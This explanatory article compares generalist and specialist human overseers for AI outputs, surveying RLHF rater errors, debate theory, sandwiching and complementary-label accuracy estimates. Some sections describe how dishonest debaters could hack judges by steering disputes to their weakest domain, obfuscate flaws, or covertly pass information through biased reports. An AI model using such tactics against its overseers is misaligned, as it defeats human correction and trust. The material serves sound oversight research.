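# Generalist and specialist human overseers for judging AI outputs across many domains

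## Why it matters who judges an AI system's outputs

Human oversight of an AI system means using people's judgements to train, test or approve it. These people, called overseers, may compare two answers to a medical question, grade a legal memo, or decide whether a piece of code is safe to run.

One AI system can answer questions in medicine, law, mathematics, programming and many other fields. Nobody knows all of these fields well, so developers have to choose who judges the system's outputs. A generalist overseer judges outputs in every domain the system covers, without special training in most of them. A specialist overseer judges only outputs from a field they have trained in. Current systems solve expert-level problems yet fail in unintuitive ways, as Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues point out in *AI alignment is a human problem*, so a system's record gives a reviewer limited guidance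 about where to look for mistakes.

### How human judgements train a model

The best-known way to use people's judgements to shape a system's behaviour is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) follows the recipe that OpenAI established with InstructGPT in 2022. Developers first train a language model to answer questions instead of just continuing a text. They then show people alternative answers to the same prompt and record which ones they prefer. They use these records to train a second model, the reward model, which scores the quality of any answer as a single number. Finally, the main model writes many answers, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm adjusts the main model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

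People never see most of the answers that the system produces during this last step. The reward model stands in for them and extends their preferences to cases that nobody reviewed. In the usual version, which takes its name from the statisticians Bradley and Terry, developers fit the scores r(A) and r(B) of two answers so that

P(a person prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A))).

This formula implies that consistent errors by overseers do more harm than random ones. Suppose overseers pick the correct answer of a pair 80 per cent of the time. The fitted gap between the scores is then ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.4, in favour of the correct answer, so training still pushes the system in the right direction. If they cannot tell the answers apart and choose at random, the gap is zero and the system learns nothing from them about correctness. If they prefer a fluent wrong answer 60 per cent of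 the time, the gap is about 0.4 in favour of the wrong answer, and training makes such answers more common. Collecting more labels from the same people would then only measure the wrong gap more precisely. Overseers working outside their field risk both guessing and being consistently wrong.

Raters make consistent errors, and Lambert lists several that pass easily to the finished model. Raters can give too much weight to the opening of an answer, and they tend to favour length, certain kinds of formatting, and answers that agree with them or flatter them. Developers can detect and correct a preference for length fairly easily. A preference for flattery is harder to deal with because it reflects human habits that the instructions to raters often do not mention. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) add time pressure as a cause of rater error,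 and warn that training can end up rewarding behaviour that looks good without being good. In *Modeling Human Beliefs About AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Lang and Forré (2025) describe how an evaluator may hold false beliefs about what the AI system did on a complex task, and then give unreliable feedback.

Some training doesn't need a person to judge each answer. Where a program can check the result, as it often can in mathematics and coding, developers reward the system for passing the check. AI models also make many of the comparisons that people once made. Lambert puts the price of one human preference judgement in 2026 at a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars, against less than a cent for an AI model's. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human data are noisy but have little bias, while AI feedback has little noise and more bias. Whether human data have little bias presumably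 depends on who the humans are. The rule fits people whose mistakes are random better than it fits a reviewer who is repeatedly fooled by polished errors in an unfamiliar field.

People still matter most where models are least reliable, and they supply the ground truth that developers test everything else against. They write benchmark questions and answer keys, and grade outputs that no program can grade. A mistake in testing affects the model indirectly, by changing what developers believe about it and therefore which training methods they keep and which versions they release. Shi and colleagues write that oversight today "bottoms out in human judgement", even when several layers of software lie between the person and the system.

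### Three ways to staff oversight

The simplest arrangement is to have the same generalists review everything. They are easier to recruit than specialists, can take the next item in the queue whatever its subject, and can apply one standard across fields. But on a technical question they may be unable to tell a right answer from a persuasive wrong one, which is the weakness shown in the arithmetic above.

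A developer can instead route each output to a specialist. This requires sorting outputs by field and having a pool of qualified people for each one. Specialists' time is scarce. Lambert reports that buyers of training data have to book labellers weeks in advance for high-demand areas such as mathematical reasoning and coding.

Whether a developer can afford specialists depends on how many judgements the system needs. Shlegeris (2024), in *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem*, argues that in the central case people could understand any single action of an AI system if they spent long enough on it. But the system takes a great many actions, so each one gets only a small share of the oversight budget. Shlegeris also suggests that more powerful models may learn more from each label, in which case the best strategy would be to buy far fewer labels and pay much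 more for each. That would favour specialists, as would a mixed scheme Lambert describes, in which an AI model judges most items and people judge only the hard ones.

The remaining option is a generalist with AI help. An AI assistant might explain technical terms, fetch evidence, or suggest where an answer is wrong. *Human-AI Complementarity*, by Bridgers, Jain and colleagues, calls research into such help "amplified oversight" and describes it as a response to the growing difficulty of verifying AI outputs. If the help works well enough, a developer can get a judgment close to a specialist's without having to find a specialist.

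An AI assistant that helps people judge outputs can pass its own errors to the person who is supposed to catch them. Shi and colleagues collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people recruited through the online platform Prolific, on 3,957 items such as factual questions, deceptive statements and unsafe plans by AI agents. Without help, majority-style verdicts from three raters were right 62.5 per cent of the time. Anthropic's Sonnet model scored 65.3 per cent, but on 12.7 per cent of the items the people were right and the model was wrong. The researchers then tried two forms of assistance. In one, Sonnet offered up to three candidate answers with short reasons. In the other, Google's Gemini split the task into parts and filled in those for which its confidence was high.

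Overall accuracy hardly changed, at 61.7 per cent with the candidate answers and 64.5 per cent with the split tasks. But on the items that the model got wrong, where human correction would have been useful, people's accuracy fell from about 36 per cent to 20.6 per cent with Sonnet's help and 21.8 per cent with Gemini's. Their accuracy rose on the items that the model got right. The comparison is observational, so the assistance may not account for the whole difference, and each method used only one model. The result is still a serious warning about assisted generalists, because a developer who looked only at average accuracy would have missed the loss.

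### The single overseer in early proposals

The idea of one person judging everything an AI system does goes back to early work on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people want. In the mid-2010s, the researcher Paul Christiano proposed "approval-directed" agents. He described an AI agent called Arthur and a human called Hugh, whom he called the overseer. Before each action, Arthur estimates how highly Hugh would rate each available option if Hugh considered it at length, then takes the option with the highest expected rating.

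The advantage of having an overseer rate an agent's actions is that nobody has to write down the agent's goals in advance. If the overseer rates carelessly, the agent probably becomes unhelpful, whereas an agent with a badly specified goal might actively work against its users. The drawback is that the agent takes only actions that look good to both it and the overseer, so the weaker of the two limits how good those actions can be. To address this, Christiano proposed starting with a simple agent and a simple overseer and strengthening both together.

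Hugh has no profession in this scheme. He rates whatever Arthur proposes, and the way to improve his ratings is to make him a more powerful overseer, for instance by giving him AI assistance. This simplification is reasonable for a thought experiment about motivation, but it leaves open what should happen when one of Arthur's actions concerns a drug dose and the next concerns a tax return.

In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell (2019) considered systems that learn human values by asking people a very large number of questions. They noted that people might answer wrongly because of bias, limited capacity for calculation, or missing domain knowledge. Judging a malpractice case, for example, may take knowledge of both medicine and law. Some questions need so many specialised fields that no one person has all the necessary expertise, they wrote, and a sufficiently advanced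 AI system could raise questions that need deeper expertise than anyone has.

This observation counts against relying on a single generalist, but it also raises a problem for specialists. Routing questions to specialists works best when each question belongs to one field. If a doctor and a lawyer each review an entire malpractice case, each may misjudge the part outside their own field, and someone still has to combine their verdicts.

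### Domain knowledge and judging ability

To judge an answer well, a person needs both domain knowledge and judging ability. Domain knowledge is what the person knows about a particular field. Judging ability is skill at weighing arguments and evidence, such as noticing that a reply does not address an objection, that two claims conflict, or that a source does not support the conclusion drawn from it. A cardiologist has domain knowledge about hearts but may not be good at weighing arguments about them.

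Irving and Askell wrote that the ability to judge "is not the same as knowledge", and asked whether it carries over from one domain to another. They cited evidence that expertise often does not. The ability to evaluate arguments might still carry over, and the case for generalist overseers depends largely on that possibility. If it does, a developer could use questions with known answers to find good judges, train them further, and then rely on them in fields where nobody can check the result. Irving and Askell called such people "superjudges", by analogy with the amateur "superforecasters" who predict world events unusually well. If judging ability does not carry over, a judge's good record on history questions is no reason to trust the same judge on chemistry or, especially, on new kinds of argument from a highly capable AI system.

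Judging ability and domain knowledge are hard to separate in practice. Irving and Askell describe an informal trial in which two people debated a question in theoretical computer science before a layperson. The layperson misunderstood the question and chose the dishonest side. The honest debater did not know what the judge was thinking, and so never corrected this easy mistake. In a second debate, a judge could ask questions throughout, which dealt with the problem. This is only one anecdote, but it suggests that a judge needs some minimum of domain knowledge to judge well, and can sometimes acquire it during the debate.

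When doctors outperform laypeople at rating medical answers, the reason may be their medical knowledge, more careful reasoning, or both. To find out whether judging ability transfers between fields, researchers have to test the same people in several fields.

### Debate, recursive critique and task decomposition

Scalable oversight covers methods that help people supervise AI systems whose work they could not reliably check unaided. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes the idea as reducing harder problems to easier ones on which human judgement is reliable. The methods are still mostly at the research stage. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) finds no documented case of a frontier AI laboratory using them in production, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cautions that they might not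 scale to superhuman systems. Three of the methods matter most for choosing an overseer, because each changes what the human has to know.

In debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a human judge picks the winner. In Irving and Askell's example, one system recommends a holiday in Alaska and the other recommends Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge has to decide whether the reply answers the objection, but does not have to think of the objection. A debate judge therefore mainly needs judging ability, plus enough domain knowledge to check a few facts as they come up. Irving and Askell suspected that debate would help judges above some threshold of ability and mislead those below it.

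In recursive critique, one AI system points out flaws in an output, another looks for flaws in that critique, and the process continues until a person can judge what is left. Deciding whether a reported bug is real and whether it matters is usually easier than searching a long program for one, although in a technical field it may still require a specialist. The person also depends on the critics to raise the important flaws.

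Task decomposition means splitting a hard question into easier ones, answering those and combining the answers. In Christiano's iterated amplification, which is one version of this, people break questions down and developers train a model to give answers consistent with the breakdown. The questions at the bottom of the breakdown, which a person must answer directly, are called leaf questions. People must judge whether the split is sensible as well as answer the leaf questions. If every leaf question is simple enough for anyone to answer, generalists can do all of the work. If some still require technical knowledge, the developer needs specialists for at least those.

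### Sandwiching

These methods are hard to test because they are meant for questions that overseers cannot answer, but an experimenter needs the right answers to score the result. In 2021 Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, proposed a way around this problem, now known as sandwiching. The experimenter picks a task on which a model is more capable than one group of people and less capable than another. The less capable group then supervises the model, with whatever help the method provides, and tries to reproduce the more capable group's judgements.

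Cotra suggested, for example, having people who cannot code train a model to write short programs, then comparing it with a model trained by software engineers. People who know little about economics or physics could do the same for long answers in those subjects. In translation, the overseers might be fluent in one language and barely know the other.

Cotra built the design around non-experts because AI seemed to be on course to surpass nearly all people in nearly all domains. If that happens, every human overseer will be in the non-expert's position, with no specialist to consult. Sandwiching lets researchers practice for that situation while experts can still check the results. Cotra therefore also wanted methods that did not depend on the researchers' understanding of a subject, since methods that did would not carry over to other subjects.

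A sandwiching experiment measures how much assistance can improve a non-expert's judgement, and uses specialists mainly to provide the standard of comparison. It does not by itself show how much the same assistance would improve a specialist's judgement. For models that outperform even the best experts, Cotra suggested giving both experts and ordinary people the best available assistance, having each group train a model, and checking whether the two models behave alike. If the assistance works as intended, the overseers' own expertise should make little difference.

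## What theory requires of the human judge

The mathematical work on debate describes conditions under which a judge of modest ability could settle questions they could never answer alone. Some of these conditions apply to the debaters. The rest apply to the judge, and a generalist may meet them in some fields but not in others.

### How a debate narrows to a leaf question

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, give the example of an AI system that writes a large software change and a second that reviews it. The reviewer claims that one function returns a wrong value for a certain input. The first system defends the value by tracing the function step by step. The reviewer then disputes a single step, a call to an outside library, claiming that the library behaves differently. The first system cites the library's documentation, and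 the reviewer replies that it describes a different version from the one in use. The judge now only has to look up which version is in use.

With each move, the debaters set aside everything they agree on. This reduces a long program, which the judge could not review in the time available, to a leaf question the judge can answer in a minute.

One small answer can settle a large question in a debate because of how the debaters choose their moves. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes all the possible arguments and replies as a tree. A debate follows only one path through the tree, but two strong debaters each make their best argument at every turn, so the result of that path is evidence about the rest. Irving and colleagues compare this to the board game Go, where an amateur who cannot evaluate a professional's moves can still watch two professionals play and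 see who wins. The method depends on the claim that lying in a debate is harder than refuting a lie, which they regard as a question for experiment.

An example adapted from theirs shows how quickly a dispute can narrow. Suppose one debater, Alice, claims there are 78,500 prime numbers below a million. The true figure is 78,498, but the judge has no time to count. Alice must say how many of the primes lie in each half of the range, and the judge checks that the two figures add up to her total. At least one of them must be wrong, and the opposing debater, Bob, points to it. Alice then has to split that figure in the same way. After twenty halvings, only one number is left, and the judge tests whether it is prime.

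The judge in this debate needs some domain knowledge, though very little. For example, a judge who does not know what a prime number is cannot answer the leaf question.

### How much a limited judge can settle

Irving and colleagues made the idea precise by replacing the person with a computer program. The program must reach its verdict in polynomial time, which means its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Computer scientists use this limit as a rough boundary between practical and impractical calculations.

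Without debaters, this judge can settle only the problems it can solve by itself. If one AI system may supply evidence, the judge can also settle problems whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check, as with a sudoku puzzle. Now let a second AI system reply. Write q for the question, x for Alice's argument, y for Bob's reply, and H for the judge's verdict, with 1 meaning that Alice wins. Alice can be sure of winning exactly when

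there is an x such that, for every y, H(q, x, y) = 1.

Each further round adds another "there is" or "for every", which allows for harder problems. If the number of rounds can grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate with perfect play can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. These include perfect play in any board game of limited length, and simulating a physical process for an exponential number of steps. A judge who can check only small things can therefore still get the right answer to enormous problems if the debaters argue perfectly. Irving and colleagues offered this as an analogy for human judges and did not expect real AI systems to reach all of PSPACE.

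Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, define debate query complexity as the smallest number of bits (single yes-or-no symbols) that a judge must inspect in the question and the transcript to be sure of the right verdict. They prove that, for every problem that debate with a polynomial-time judge can settle, this number need only grow with the logarithm of the question's length. For a question a million bits long, the judge needs to inspect about 20 bits.

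This result comes from cross-examination. Alice writes out every step of a calculation, and Bob names one step that does not follow. If the calculation has s steps, the judge reads log₂ s bits to learn which step Bob means, then three more bits for Alice's result at that step and the step's two inputs. For a million steps this comes to about 23 bits. About 20 of them locate the step, and the judge then checks a single elementary operation. No protocol can do much better when the answer depends on every bit of an n-bit question, because the judge must then inspect at least log₂ n bits. A judge who reads at random and accepts some risk of error saves only about three bits.

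A developer who needs only one ruling per debate can afford to pay more for it, and so might hire a specialist. But the result does not translate directly into working hours. The theorem counts only what the judge reads, so the transcript may be very long. A person ruling on one step of a legal argument also has to understand the terms in it, whereas checking one bit of a calculation requires no context.

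### The human as an oracle

These theorems assume that the judge carries out every check correctly. *Debate is efficient with your time* also assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power. It leaves open how many queries a judge would need if some of them required human value judgements.

Other proofs do include human judgement, which they model as an oracle, a black box that answers a question in a single step. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) observe in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* that all earlier theoretical work on debate models people in this way. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) point out in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* that, as a result, the human in formal analyses of debate cannot be wrong, because human judgements define what is correct.

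The proofs model the human judge as an oracle, which answers a question about anatomy as reliably as one about contract law. The oracle could represent an ideal generalist or a system that sends each question to the right specialist, and the mathematics would be the same. The proofs show that a few correct human answers can be enough, but they don't establish who can give them.

Some proofs let the oracle's answers vary at random, as different people's answers would. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) describes one such protocol, from earlier work by Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras. When the debaters disagree about a step, the judge asks the oracle the same question many times and estimates how often it answers yes. The protocol's formula requires roughly 20 million samples or more per dispute, even when the final result is no more sensitive than the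 human answers. The formula uses constants that are convenient for a proof, so this figure is not an estimate of how many samples would be needed in practice. The more serious limitation is that repetition removes only random error, so any false belief that most laypeople share remains.

### When the leaf question needs a specialist

Irving and colleagues considered a debate about a proof that runs to thousands of pages, in mathematics the judge has never studied. Alice claims that the first mistake is in a certain lemma. Bob defends it, and they narrow the dispute to a single inference in category theory. They agree that the "free functor" is the "left adjoint" of a "forgetful functor", that forgetful functors are unique, and that left adjoints are unique. Alice denies that it follows that the free functor is unique.

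A judge who knows none of these terms can still see that Alice is wrong, because if a thing is the only X of the only Y, there is only one such thing. Alice also cannot keep rejecting one premise after another, because Alice began by naming the location of the first mistake. The judge applies logic and relies on the debaters' agreement in place of domain knowledge.

Irving and colleagues expected this example to make readers uneasy, and asked how well people can check statements made of words they do not understand. A dishonest debater might include a step that looks logical but has a hidden flaw. They also worried that a judge may understand any three consecutive statements in a debate of a hundred, yet be unable to follow the whole debate.

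Other leaf questions have no logical form that a layperson could check. Suppose two systems debating a diagnosis narrow their disagreement to whether a faint shadow on a scan is a tumour or an artefact of the machine. A radiologist answers by trained recognition and may not be able to break the answer into simpler steps. A lawyer asked whether a court would find a delay "reasonable" may have the same difficulty. Irving and colleagues acknowledged that, although a judge can verify a mechanical procedure that uses unfamiliar concepts, people routinely reason with complex concepts in ways that nobody knows how to formalise.

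A developer could then send only the leaf question to a specialist. This would save most of the specialist's time and help with questions that span several fields. Once the debaters have narrowed a malpractice case to one disputed point, that point may well concern only medicine or only law. Someone must still recognise which field it belongs to, and a generalist who does not notice that a leaf question is technical will answer it without consulting a specialist. The specialist also does not see the rest of the case, and the ruling may only eliminate one answer without showing which of the others is right.

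If nobody available can answer the leaf question, the safest verdict is that the debate has not settled the matter. Irving and colleagues proposed instructing judges to reward a debater who admits ignorance and successfully argues that it is justified. They considered honest ignorance acceptable but thought successful lies could be disastrous. A generalist can follow that instruction only if they recognise the limits of their own knowledge.

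### Flaws that neither debater can find

Debate can also fail when the judge answers every leaf question correctly. A dishonest debater can break a false claim into parts so that everyone knows one part is wrong but nobody can tell which. The researcher Beth Barnes described this obfuscated arguments problem in 2020, after it had appeared in experiments.

The standard example uses a very large number that is the product of two large primes. A quick test shows that the number is not prime, but there is no publicly known efficient way to find its factors. Alice claims that the number is prime, and supports this by dividing the possible values of the smaller factor into ten ranges and claiming that none of them contains a factor. Bob knows from the quick test that one of the ten claims is false, but has to guess which. If Alice divides the chosen range into ten twice more, Bob has one chance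 in a thousand of choosing the range that contains the factor. Otherwise the judge looks at a range that contains no factor and correctly rules in favour of Alice.

A more expert judge at the leaf would give the same ruling. A number theorist could run the quick test and reject Alice's claim at once, but that would be answering the original question directly, and debate is meant for questions the judge cannot answer that way. Hiring specialists therefore does not solve this problem, and the rules of the debate have to change.

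In the prover-estimator protocol of Brown-Cohen and colleagues, Bob no longer has to locate the false part:

1. Alice, the prover, breaks the claim into sub-claims.
2. Bob, the estimator, gives each sub-claim a probability of being true.
3. Alice chooses a sub-claim to pursue, and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high, too low or about right.
4. The debaters repeat these steps on the chosen sub-claim until they reach a leaf question, which a human answers.

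Alice gains only by correctly predicting the direction of Bob's errors, and gains more when the errors are large. In the ten-range example, Bob can give each sub-claim a 90 per cent chance of being true. Alice will probably choose a true one, for which Bob's estimate is off by only 10 percentage points. If she hides the flaw again at the next level, Bob's estimate is off by about one point. A prover who, like Bob, cannot find the flaw gains almost nothing by hiding it.

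The drawback is that Bob can defeat a correct argument that depends on many delicate parts by calling each part slightly doubtful. The guarantee for an honest prover therefore covers only stable arguments. An argument is stable with constant ρ if its conclusion changes with probability at most ρε whenever each sub-claim has probability at most ε of being judged wrongly. The first version of the paper defined stability incorrectly, which made its main theorem wrong. A July 2026 revision corrected the definition and the theorem.

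Li and colleagues illustrate stability with an example. Suppose a claim counts as true if most published papers support it, and Alice asserts that two-thirds of them do. If the claim is false, at least a sixth of all the papers must be wrongly counted as support. Bob can pick one supporting paper at random and have at least a (1/6)/(2/3), or one in four, chance of finding one that was wrongly counted, so this argument has ρ = 4. But if Alice asserts that 50 papers out of 99 support the claim, a single wrongly counted paper would overturn it, and Bob might have to check all 50, so ρ = 50.

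In their own protocol, Bob can win by showing that Alice's argument is too fragile in this sense. Otherwise Bob samples a sub-claim and the debate continues there. Honesty is then each debater's best strategy, whatever the other does. This guarantee covers each individual question, whereas the prover-estimator guarantee against a dishonest prover holds only on average over many questions.

These results suit some subjects better than others. Drug trials and historical questions often rest on many separate pieces of evidence, so one mistaken judgement does little damage. In a chain of ten steps that must all hold, ρ is 10, and random sampling is no less work than checking every step. Li and colleagues regard the restriction as natural for fuzzy human judgements, since people should distrust a conclusion that would fail if they misjudged one item.

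Both protocols still end with a ruling from the human oracle. In prover-estimator debate, the stakes grow by a factor of ρ in each round, so the final round, in which the human rules, counts the most. The proof relies on an honest prover recovering any earlier losses in that round, which the prover cannot count on if the human answers the leaf question wrongly. Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can do better as long as it treats human judgement as a black box. Further progress would have to use some knowledge of how human judgements are structured, and one obvious candidate is which people are reliable on which subjects.

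### A threshold of judging ability

Real judges make mistakes, and the effect depends on what the debaters learn from those mistakes. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell describe debate as an amplifier. A biased judge who is willing to change their mind may reach unbiased verdicts, because an honest debater can point out the bias. But a judge who welcomes any argument for what they already believe may become more biased, because the debaters have a reason to supply such arguments. Irving and Askell therefore suspect that debate helps only judges above some threshold of ability.

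A simple case shows how a threshold in judge quality could arise. Suppose that, with a certain judge, the best honest argument beats the best dishonest one 55 per cent of the time. Debaters trained to win will learn to be honest, and their answers may become far more reliable than 55 per cent. If the figure is 45 per cent with a slightly worse judge, the same training teaches them to deceive. The result depends on the judge's accuracy against the most persuasive lie available, which may be much lower than the judge's accuracy on ordinary questions.

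A judge might fall below the threshold because of belief bias, the tendency to assess an argument by whether its conclusion already seems true. Irving and colleagues noted that a debate follows only one path, so an honest debater may build on a premise that both debaters accept and the judge does not. Generalists are particularly at risk because they bring popular misconceptions to most of the fields they judge. A judge may also miss a flaw that a debater has pointed out. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) tested an AI model as the judge on a logic task and found that 11 of its 12 wrong verdicts came from its own logical errors and that the losing debater had often identified the flaw.

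Irving and Askell called the threshold model an intuition. They warned that the middle region, where debate neither clearly helps nor clearly harms, might be very wide. They also warned that the threshold might vary by question, so that even strong judges would fall short on many questions. This second possibility is the most relevant to generalists, because the same person could be well above the threshold for history and below it for pharmacology.

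### Judge hacking and the weakest domain

Judge hacking means winning a judge's approval by exploiting the judge's errors instead of by being right. Voudouris, Witte and Akata analysed it in *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (2026). According to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), Voudouris and colleagues show that systematic errors by judges could let dishonest debaters win. They argue that a debate system has to withstand the worst claims an adversary could steer it towards, not just perform well on average.

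An invented example shows how much these two standards can differ. A generalist judges outputs in ten equally common domains, picking the right answer 90 per cent of the time in nine of them and 40 per cent of the time in the tenth. The average is (9 × 90 + 40)/10, or 85 per cent, which a developer might find acceptable.

Because training depends on the judge's accuracy in each domain rather than on the average, this generalist's comparisons push the system towards right answers in the nine domains they judge well and towards wrong answers in the tenth, even if nobody intends any deception.

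Many questions touch several fields, so a dishonest debater who has learned where the judge is weak can steer the dispute there. If half of all leaf questions end up in the tenth domain, the judge's accuracy falls from 85 to 65 per cent. If all of them do, it falls to 40 per cent, although the judge is as capable as before. Testing a generalist on a representative sample of questions would not reveal this, because a trained debater does not choose questions representatively. A developer would need to know the judge's accuracy in each domain, preferably against arguments designed to mislead.

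Evidence from AI judges suggests that such exploitation is likely. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) tested a weaker AI model as the judge of stronger debaters. Its authors believe that, with current models and protocols, debate training leads to judge hacking unless developers restrict the debaters. Limits of up to 150 words, the longest they tested, prevented it. But a short limit leaves an honest critic less room to explain a subtle error, and a judge who is new to the field needs the longest explanations.

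A debater can influence the judge even when the verdict is correct. Holland and colleagues point out that a debater can usually win with many different sets of true statements, and can choose among them for other purposes. In their model, a debater can use small biases in its reports to pass the judge information unrelated to the question without hurting its chances of winning. The amount of this information can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. This may matter more for generalists, who learn much of what they know about a field from the debates and have little else to compare it with.

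### Majority votes

A developer might try to correct individual errors by using several judges. The classic result here is the jury theorem of the eighteenth-century French mathematician Condorcet. If each member of a jury is right with probability p, independently of the others, a majority of seven is right with probability

C(7,4)p⁴(1−p)³ + C(7,5)p⁵(1−p)² + C(7,6)p⁶(1−p) + p⁷,

where C(7,4) is the number of ways to choose four people from seven, and so on. For judges who are right 60 per cent of the time, this comes to about 71 per cent. For judges who are right 40 per cent of the time, it comes to about 29 per cent. Voting strengthens whatever tendency the judges already have, and a larger jury does so more strongly.

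If seven independent generalists of the same ability replace the single generalist in the ten domains and decide by majority vote, accuracy rises from 90 to 99.7 per cent in the nine good domains but falls from 40 to 29 per cent in the tenth. Average accuracy rises from 85 to about 93 per cent, so the developer sees a clear improvement even though the weakest domain has become easier to exploit.

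Adding one specialist to the jury helps little. If six members are right 40 per cent of the time in the tenth domain and the seventh is right 90 per cent of the time, a simple majority is right only about 43 per cent of the time, because the six generalists usually outvote the specialist. To benefit from the specialist, the developer has to know whose vote should count for more on which question, which largely means going back to routing questions by field.

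Independence is also a strong assumption. People who have read the same textbooks and news stories make some of the same mistakes, and if all seven jurors always made the same mistakes, they would be no better than one. Voudouris, Witte and Akata propose diverse juries as a remedy for judge hacking, but warn that majority voting fails when jurors share a bias. Carro and colleagues found that when most of a panel of identical AI judges had been given the same false belief, voting preserved the error, and going from three judges to seven brought no significant gain. Diversity among generalists helps if some of them understand the field, but it does little against a misconception that nearly everyone outside the field holds.

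### Judges who carry out checks imperfectly

Zhang and colleagues drop the assumption that the human is always right. Their setting is closer to consultancy than to debate, because one AI system defends a claim and a person questions it. The person accepts the claim once enough checks have passed, and rejects it if any check fails or time runs out. In their example, an organiser checks an AI system's claim that a conference timetable contains no conflicts. If the timetable must satisfy J requirements and the organiser checks one at random, a faulty timetable fails that check with probability at least 1/J, however persuasive the AI system is.

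Their analysis separates two sources of error. A check may pass a false claim even when the person does it perfectly, as when the organiser happens to pick a requirement that the timetable meets. The person may also do the check wrongly. Given a limit on each error rate, Zhang and colleagues calculate how many checks are needed to keep the risk of accepting a false claim below a chosen level, and how likely a true claim is to pass them all. Adding checks lowers the risk of accepting a false claim but raises the risk of rejecting a true one.

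A hypothetical example shows how this affects the choice of reviewer. Suppose that a properly executed check passes a false claim at most 40 per cent of the time, and that the developer wants to accept no more than 5 per cent of false claims. A specialist carries out 5 per cent of checks wrongly. Adding the two rates gives at most a 45 per cent chance that a false claim passes any one check, so requiring claims to pass four checks is enough (0.45⁴ is about 4 per cent). A true claim then survives with a probability of at least 0.95⁴, or 81 per cent, as long as the AI system answers every question adequately. A generalist who carries out 20 per cent of checks wrongly needs six checks to meet the same standard (0.6⁶ is about 5 per cent). The minimum chance that a true claim survives then drops to 0.8⁶, or 26 per cent, so the generalist may reject most true claims.

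Making the checks easier can narrow this difference. Zhang and colleagues model a person's reliability as depending on effort, expertise, fatigue and the mental load of the check. They identify cases in which a series of small checks meets both targets but one large check requiring the same total effort does not. In one calculation, five small random checks were enough to verify the product of two tables of numbers, but redoing the multiplication was not. They assumed the mental loads in that calculation and used only AI models in their simulations, so the error rates of real reviewers still need to be measured. A developer would need to measure a generalist's error rate separately in each field. A developer who relied on a single rate averaged over ten fields would accept reviews in the weakest field that fall well short of the standard.

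## Dividing the judgement among narrow specialists

There may be no specialist who can judge the whole answer to a question that spans several fields, like the malpractice case. In *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) start from the idea that a specialist may still be able to rule out their own field. For example, a cardiologist who cannot diagnose a patient may still know that the illness is not cardiovascular.

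The cardiologist's statement is a complementary label. Unlike an ordinary label, it marks one answer as wrong without identifying the right one. Yin and colleagues show how to estimate an AI system's accuracy from many complementary labels, even if nobody can answer the questions in full.

### From "not my field" to an accuracy estimate

The method applies to multiple-choice questions with K options, each of which belongs to a different specialist's field. For each question:

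1. The developer picks one of the K specialists at random.
2. The specialist says whether the option in their field is the right answer.
3. A yes gives an ordinary label for that question, and a no gives a complementary label.

The AI system answers the same questions. For those with complementary labels, the developer calculates q, the share of questions on which the system avoided the ruled-out option. This share is higher than the system's accuracy because the system can avoid one wrong option by choosing another.

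Let A be the true accuracy. A system that answers correctly always avoids the ruled-out option. A system that answers wrongly has chosen one of K − 1 wrong options, and because the developer picked the specialist at random, the chance that the specialist ruled out that very option is 1/(K − 1). On average, therefore,

q = A + (1 − A)(1 − 1/(K − 1)) = (A + K − 2)/(K − 1).

Solving for A gives the estimate:

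A = (K − 1)q − (K − 2).

With four options, a system that avoided the ruled-out one on 95 per cent of items has an estimated accuracy of 3 × 0.95 − 2, or 85 per cent. A system that was always wrong would still avoid the ruled-out option two-thirds of the time, which the formula converts to an accuracy of zero.

This figure describes the whole system. With four options, a complementary label exposes only a third of the system's wrong answers, so the method is better for testing a system than for approving a particular output.

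### The cost of weaker labels

The formula multiplies q by K − 1, which also multiplies any random error in q. With n complementary labels, the variance of the estimate is (A + K − 2)(1 − A)/n, compared with A(1 − A)/n for n ordinary labels. To match the precision of n ordinary labels, a developer therefore needs

n(1 + (K − 2)/A)

complementary labels. That is about 3.4 times as many for a system with 85 per cent accuracy on four-option questions. With 16 options and 20 per cent accuracy, it is 71 times as many.

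The procedure also yields some ordinary labels, because on average one question in K goes to the specialist whose option is right. From 400 four-option questions, a developer can expect about 100 ordinary labels and 300 complementary ones. Yin and colleagues estimate the accuracy separately from each group, then average the two estimates, giving more weight to the one with less variance. At 85 per cent accuracy, the estimate from ordinary labels has a standard deviation of 3.6 percentage points and the estimate from complementary labels has one of 3.8, so their weights are 53 and 47 per cent. The combined estimate has a standard deviation of 2.6 points. Yin and colleagues also tried a maximum-likelihood method, which uses the accuracy that best explains both sets of labels, and it gave nearly the same results.

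With 16 options and 20 per cent accuracy, the ordinary labels receive 83 per cent of the weight, even though they are outnumbered 15 to 1. Most of the information then comes from specialists who can confirm the right answer, which is awkward for a method intended for questions where that may be impossible.

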